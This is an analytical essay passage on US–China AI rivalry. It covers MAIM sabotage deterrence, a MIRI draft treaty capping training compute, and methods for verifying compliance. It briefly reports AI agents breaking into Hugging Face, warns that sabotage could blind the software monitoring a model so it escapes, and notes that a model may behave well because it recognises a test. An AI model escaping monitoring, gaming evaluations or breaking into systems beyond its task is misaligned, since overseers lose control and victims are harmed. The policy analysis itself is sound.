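MAIM's supporters tend to overlook the risk that a state will mistake covert sabotage for an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja say that fear of sabotage can deter a state even if it cannot tell who was responsible. But they also want early attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and Beijing cannot heed that warning if it thinks a cooling system has simply failed. Sabotage could also cause the loss of control that the president wants to prevent, if it damages the software that monitors the model or leaves staff too busy with hackers to notice an escape.

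### The same crisis with the roles reversed

China is more likely than the United States to consider sabotage, because American companies are ahead. If Chinese intelligence told Xi that an American company was three months from automated research, he could learn a good deal about the project from the company's publications and talkative employees, and more from hackers. But he would not know whether Trump controlled the project or had even heard of it.

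Delaney's list of Xi's options ranges from cyberattacks to a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could wreck electronics across the country. Xi could also pay American criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would do little in three months because the company would already have its chips. Data centres abroad might be tempting targets, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that they will attract more attention from adversaries as they multiply.

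Xi might decide not to sabotage American AI projects. Mueller suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that China could let the Americans develop advanced AI first, steal the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would then destroy something Beijing hoped to copy. This plan would work only if theft remained possible and China had enough compute to run what it stole.

If Xi did attack, Trump would face public anger and pressure to retaliate. Even if he preferred to give in, he would find it harder than Xi would to make a company stop. Deterrence works best on a government that can make its own companies comply, so in this respect the threat would work better against China than against the United States.

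An accident could set off the same crisis. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese AI developer instead of Hugging Face, Beijing could have mistaken the break-in for the start of an American sabotage campaign.

### Whether either government has adopted the idea

MAIM's supporters predicted in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that it would become the default arrangement as countries recognized the possibility. By December 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects. Mazarr, writing before the incidents of that summer, thought neither side saw the race in these terms. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and Chinese experts expected a gradual contest without sudden defeat.

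Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will delay AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. He gets this figure by multiplying a 70 percent chance that China comes to believe an American superintelligence would leave it powerless, a 60 percent chance that it then attacks effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. These are personal guesses, and the last two are linked, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. But even a much lower figure would be worrying, since some of the attacks he considers could start a nuclear war.

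A few people outside government want to go further. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Insane proposal", September 2026) reported that an American expert had recommended military strikes on Chinese data centres to prevent a breakthrough in superintelligence. RAND's analysts have mostly moved in the other direction. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr also suggests that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The AI items in the September 2026 agreements contain no such promise.

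American chip export controls are the closest thing to MAIM in practice, because they deliberately hold back a rival's AI. But the controls apply whatever Chinese developers do, so they give Beijing no reason to avoid any particular kind of research. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that military hackers need little reason to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, so both countries may have done this in secret. Such preparations could be useful in a war, but they cannot deter a government that does not know about them.

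## Proposals for internationally verified limits on AI

A treaty could slow AI development without either government threatening the other's data centres, but only if each could check what the other was doing. The most detailed draft so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for MIRI. The draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition, open to all other countries, that would halt the development of superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty.

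### A limit on computation

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a training run will produce, so the draft limits the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a chip performs. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A model that existed before the treaty could receive at most 10²³ operations of further training.

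Companies already train models above these limits. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the proposed maximum. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and because developers get more out of the same amount each year.

Under the draft, anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent computing power in other chips, would have to keep them in a registered building that inspectors can enter, though the owner could still use them remotely. If one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, 16 of them need a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An owner of unregistered chips could therefore train a small model in secret, but training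 a banned one would be impractical. Inspectors would look for larger clusters first because they are much faster.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
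| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, inspectors would find clusters of each size at about the time they could finish a banned training run. The draft sets conflicting deadlines for registering the smallest clusters, because one article gives countries 120 days to register everything while an appendix allows two years.

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, and even the Chinese government may not know where they all are.

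### Research bans, inspections and force

A limit on computation would lose its effect if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today with only 10²², which the draft allows without permission. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on faster AI chips and on training spread over many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

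American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and serve as auditors at some companies. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. They admit that a few people with ordinary computers and a new approach might escape notice. American courts could also object. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether it could block publication.

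A country that suspected a secret data centre could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. However, an executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only founding members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, is stricter, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The other side could still learn something from a refusal, and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites.

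If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow "protective actions" up to military strikes on data centres, and members would promise not to retaliate. This is close to MAIM, except that the draft lists the forbidden acts and requires an attacker to explain publicly what would make it stop. Scher and colleagues cite the UN Charter's right of self-defence, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that a training run is one. A nuclear power also seems unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate after somebody had bombed one of its data centres.

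The treaty would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have reliably solved alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods work, and a cautious international project is ready to take over. The treaty's articles don't include these conditions. They leave any change to the executive council, where Washington or Beijing alone could keep the limits in place indefinitely. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. A government that wanted to leave because it no longer trusted its rival would be unlikely to give up that computing power.

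The draft also rests on an assumption that has weakened since 2025. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because they thought that running existing models could not do much to advance AI research. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing research tasks that took hours, though often with human help. A treaty signed now might also have to control how companies use the models they already have, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much more intrusive.

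### Red lines, biological weapons and conditional pacing

Narrower agreements would require less of both governments. A red line, for example, bans a particular use or behaviour of AI, regardless of the amount of computation involved. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Scientists from both countries had already proposed a ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission. The only comparable rule that Washington and Beijing have both put in writing is their 2024 pledge to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control.

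Red lines are easy to support because few governments want an AI that copies itself. But a state could break such a rule without meaning to, just as OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. To be enforceable, a red line would have to state what developers must do, such as test for the behaviour before release and report any escape.

Amodei's proposal to the Security Council began with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids countries to make such weapons by any method, so the ban would add duties for AI companies, such as testing their models and blocking dangerous requests. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using AI. The main practical difficulty is that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The ban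 would do little directly to prevent loss of control, but it would give testers in both countries practice working to a common standard.

Conditional pacing goes further by requiring every developer to stop when a defined danger appears. Until then, they carry on as usual. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar rule among its examples, under which a developer must not develop a model further or deploy it widely while the model poses security risks that nobody can manage.

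One advantage of this design over an immediate halt is that governments do not have to agree on how likely the danger is. A leader who puts the chance at 5 percent could sign because they expect to face a halt only one time in 20, while a leader who puts it at 40 percent could sign the same text because it offers protection in the cases that matter most.

Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a trigger, because by the time a test detects a dangerous ability, the model already exists and its owner has to guard it. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. A developer might avoid running a test that could shut it down, so somebody else would have to run it. On the draft's schedule, inspectors would need about 100 days to find every cluster of more than 100 chips. If they started looking only after the trigger, a cheat would have months to finish. Conditional pacing would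 therefore work only if both countries had registered their chips and admitted inspectors while they still thought the danger was remote.

### Ways to check compliance and ways to cheat

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, interviewed 18 experts and looked for checks that would work against a government determined to cheat. Inspectors would have to establish whether the developer trained and ran its models as declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the registered data centres did anything else, and whether there are any hidden data centres. A government could cheat by evading the checks on just one of these points, so a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest set of checks.

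| Method | Readiness | How a cheat could beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from factory to disposal | Practical for new chips, harder for those already sold | Use smuggled or older chips |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Available now for large sites | Disguise the site as another kind of plant, or split it up |
| On-site inspections | Well tested in arms control | Keep the inspectors from learning where to look |
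| Security features inside AI chips | On the market in limited form, probably not secure enough | Exploit a flaw, or have the manufacturer build one in |
| Devices that tap the data passing between chips | Need development; the best versions need redesigned hardware | Make banned work look like permitted work |
| Power sensors, plus re-running samples of declared work | Unsolved technical problems | Hide a small project in the margin of error |
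| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Use a small, loyal and closely watched team |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | Coach the staff to lie |
| National intelligence | In use now | Good counterintelligence |

In theory, security features inside the chips would give the clearest view of how they are used, because each chip would keep a record of its work that the owner could not alter. But existing features have proved vulnerable. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component that Intel had certified to a high standard, and in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's systems of this type. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that few of the many proposed designs are ready to deploy.

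Britain's AI Security Institute has nevertheless used such features in a trial with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

Sensors outside the chips avoid some of these problems but are less precise. Inspectors could re-run random parts of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust, then check whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity. If a hypothetical data centre drew 100 megawatts and the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 10 percent, the owner could hide 10 megawatts, enough to power about 14,000 H100s. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than a day.

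The draft treaty therefore requires much finer measurement than these methods provide. Baker and colleagues aim to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but two thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 16 times as many operations as the draft allows. Inspectors could narrow this gap by requiring slow cables between chips, because training a large model needs much faster connections than answering users' questions. The draft would let inspectors impose such restrictions and have chips switched off if nobody can verify their use.

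Verification methods that rely on people need the least new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret, but automation could shrink these teams. Whistleblowing would also work better against the United States than against China, where an engineer who talked to foreign inspectors could go to prison. The draft tries to correct this by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

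Combining verification methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks, each with a 40 percent chance of catching a cheat, would together catch one about 78 percent of the time, slightly above the rate needed in the illustrative game at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. But a government that can scare its engineers out of whistleblowing can also coach them for interviews, so those two checks are likely to fail together.

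Little money has gone to the missing verification technology. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading design, about the price of 140 H100 chips.

### Missiles, germs and data centres

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Inspectors could visit missile sites for 13 years. They also watched the gates of a former missile factory in each country, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles leaving. The treaty banned the whole class of missile, so a single one would have proved a violation.

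The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Some Soviet scientists had believed that the Americans were cheating too.

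A data centre with 100,000 chips is at least as easy to find as a missile base, because it needs special power lines and gives off a great deal of heat. Its use is harder to verify because, as in a biology laboratory, the same equipment can serve a harmless purpose or a forbidden one. Inspectors can count the chips without examining the software, but they need to see what the chips are running to tell whether a company is operating a chatbot or training a new model.

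Private ownership of AI companies is a smaller obstacle to verified limits than it seems. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 that made private chemical companies comply with it. AI companies would resist a similar law harder because their secrets are more valuable than those of most chemical plants, but the 1998 law is a precedent for making private companies comply with an arms control treaty.

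Speed is a more serious difference. Building a missile force takes years, which gives the other side time to respond, but in little more than a day, 10,000 chips could finish a training run that the draft bans. Negotiators took about six years to reach the missile treaty, while the best AI models change every few months. The draft deals with this by letting the head of its technical body tighten limits for 30 days without waiting for the council.

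Even the missile treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew. The right to inspect had expired in 2001, and years later the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile. American officials also complained that the treaty had never covered China, which had built many missiles of the same type. Verification let each side see what the other was doing for a time, but it could not keep either side in the treaty once its interests changed.

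### From Bletchley to the Security Council

Global meetings on AI have produced much weaker commitments than these proposals call for. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and 26 other countries signed in November 2023, set no limits on AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a level they would set themselves. This was a form of conditional pacing without outside verification. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul.

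The positions reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and the United States and Britain refused. The summits' name also changed, from "AI Safety" at Bletchley to "AI Action" in Paris and "AI Impact" in New Delhi in February 2026, as the hosts turned their attention to economic growth.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025 to assess the evidence on AI, somewhat like the UN-backed panel on climate change. The AI panel cannot set rules, but its reports could give Washington and Beijing the same evidence of danger. However, the United States voted against appointing the members, so US leaders may not trust the conclusions.

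In September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the United States and China both abstained. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that proposals for international oversight were a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He compared people who warn about AI to those who warned about global warming, and said that AI was bigger than the industrial revolution and he would not stifle its growth.

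The next day Altman and Amodei addressed a Security Council session that France had organised on malicious use and loss of control of AI. They warned that people could lose control of AI systems, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that their proposals focused on human control, international testing standards and preventing misuse. The organisers had also invited DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements.

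PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that some analysts and former government evaluators thought Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Common standards could suit large companies that can afford the tests. But if outsiders ran the tests, the standards would make it harder for either company to be the judge of its own models.

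The Security Council could not have imposed rules on the US or China, because both have a veto. Two days after the session, Trump and Xi announced their own dialogue. Trump evidently objected more to letting other countries supervise American companies than to discussing AI with China. China supports a role for the UN, but its abstention suggests that it does not want the UN to set binding limits either.

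### Objections from governments and developers

Sovereignty is the objection most likely to defeat a strict treaty in Washington. The draft would allow a Chinese inspector in an American data centre to refuse an American company permission to train a model, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to accept that. Beijing would have similar objections to American inspectors, who might discover how far behind its developers were or what its armed forces were doing. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but each exemption makes cheating easier to hide. Technical research on verification often avoids these questions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, assesses only whether methods would work and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

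Governments could also misuse the tools. Officials who know where every AI researcher works could use that knowledge against dissidents, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that others might use verification methods to cause harm. Scher and colleagues reply that a few people in control of a superintelligence would be a much greater threat to freedom. That is a good argument only if superintelligence is close rather than decades away.

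The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would greatly limit innovation. They accept that it would give up some benefits of AI, hurt financial markets and end the American lead. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not build more capable general ones, and Nvidia could not design faster AI chips. Conditional pacing would postpone most of these losses and might avoid them, which makes it much easier to defend to voters and investors.

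Any careful agreement would have to be stricter with developers of open-weight models, because they cannot withdraw a model after a failed test. This gives those developers a particular complaint, and Beijing could see such a rule as aimed at China. Verification would also be of little help with models that people have already downloaded, because the methods of Baker and colleagues cover large-scale computing and a criminal can run a downloaded model on far fewer chips.

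Other countries would have reason to fear that the United States and China were trying to keep them from catching up. Under the draft, countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips, and those that joined would have to accept amendments that only the executive council votes on. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty caused similar resentment by letting five countries keep their nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory, never joined, and built its own bomb.

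A treaty between Washington and Beijing could not ignore other countries for long, because Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developers to catch up within a couple of years if nobody restrains them. Their draft treaty offers members supervised access to chips and AI services. Developing countries may want more, including a vote on the rules, and China is already courting them through its World AI Cooperation Organization.
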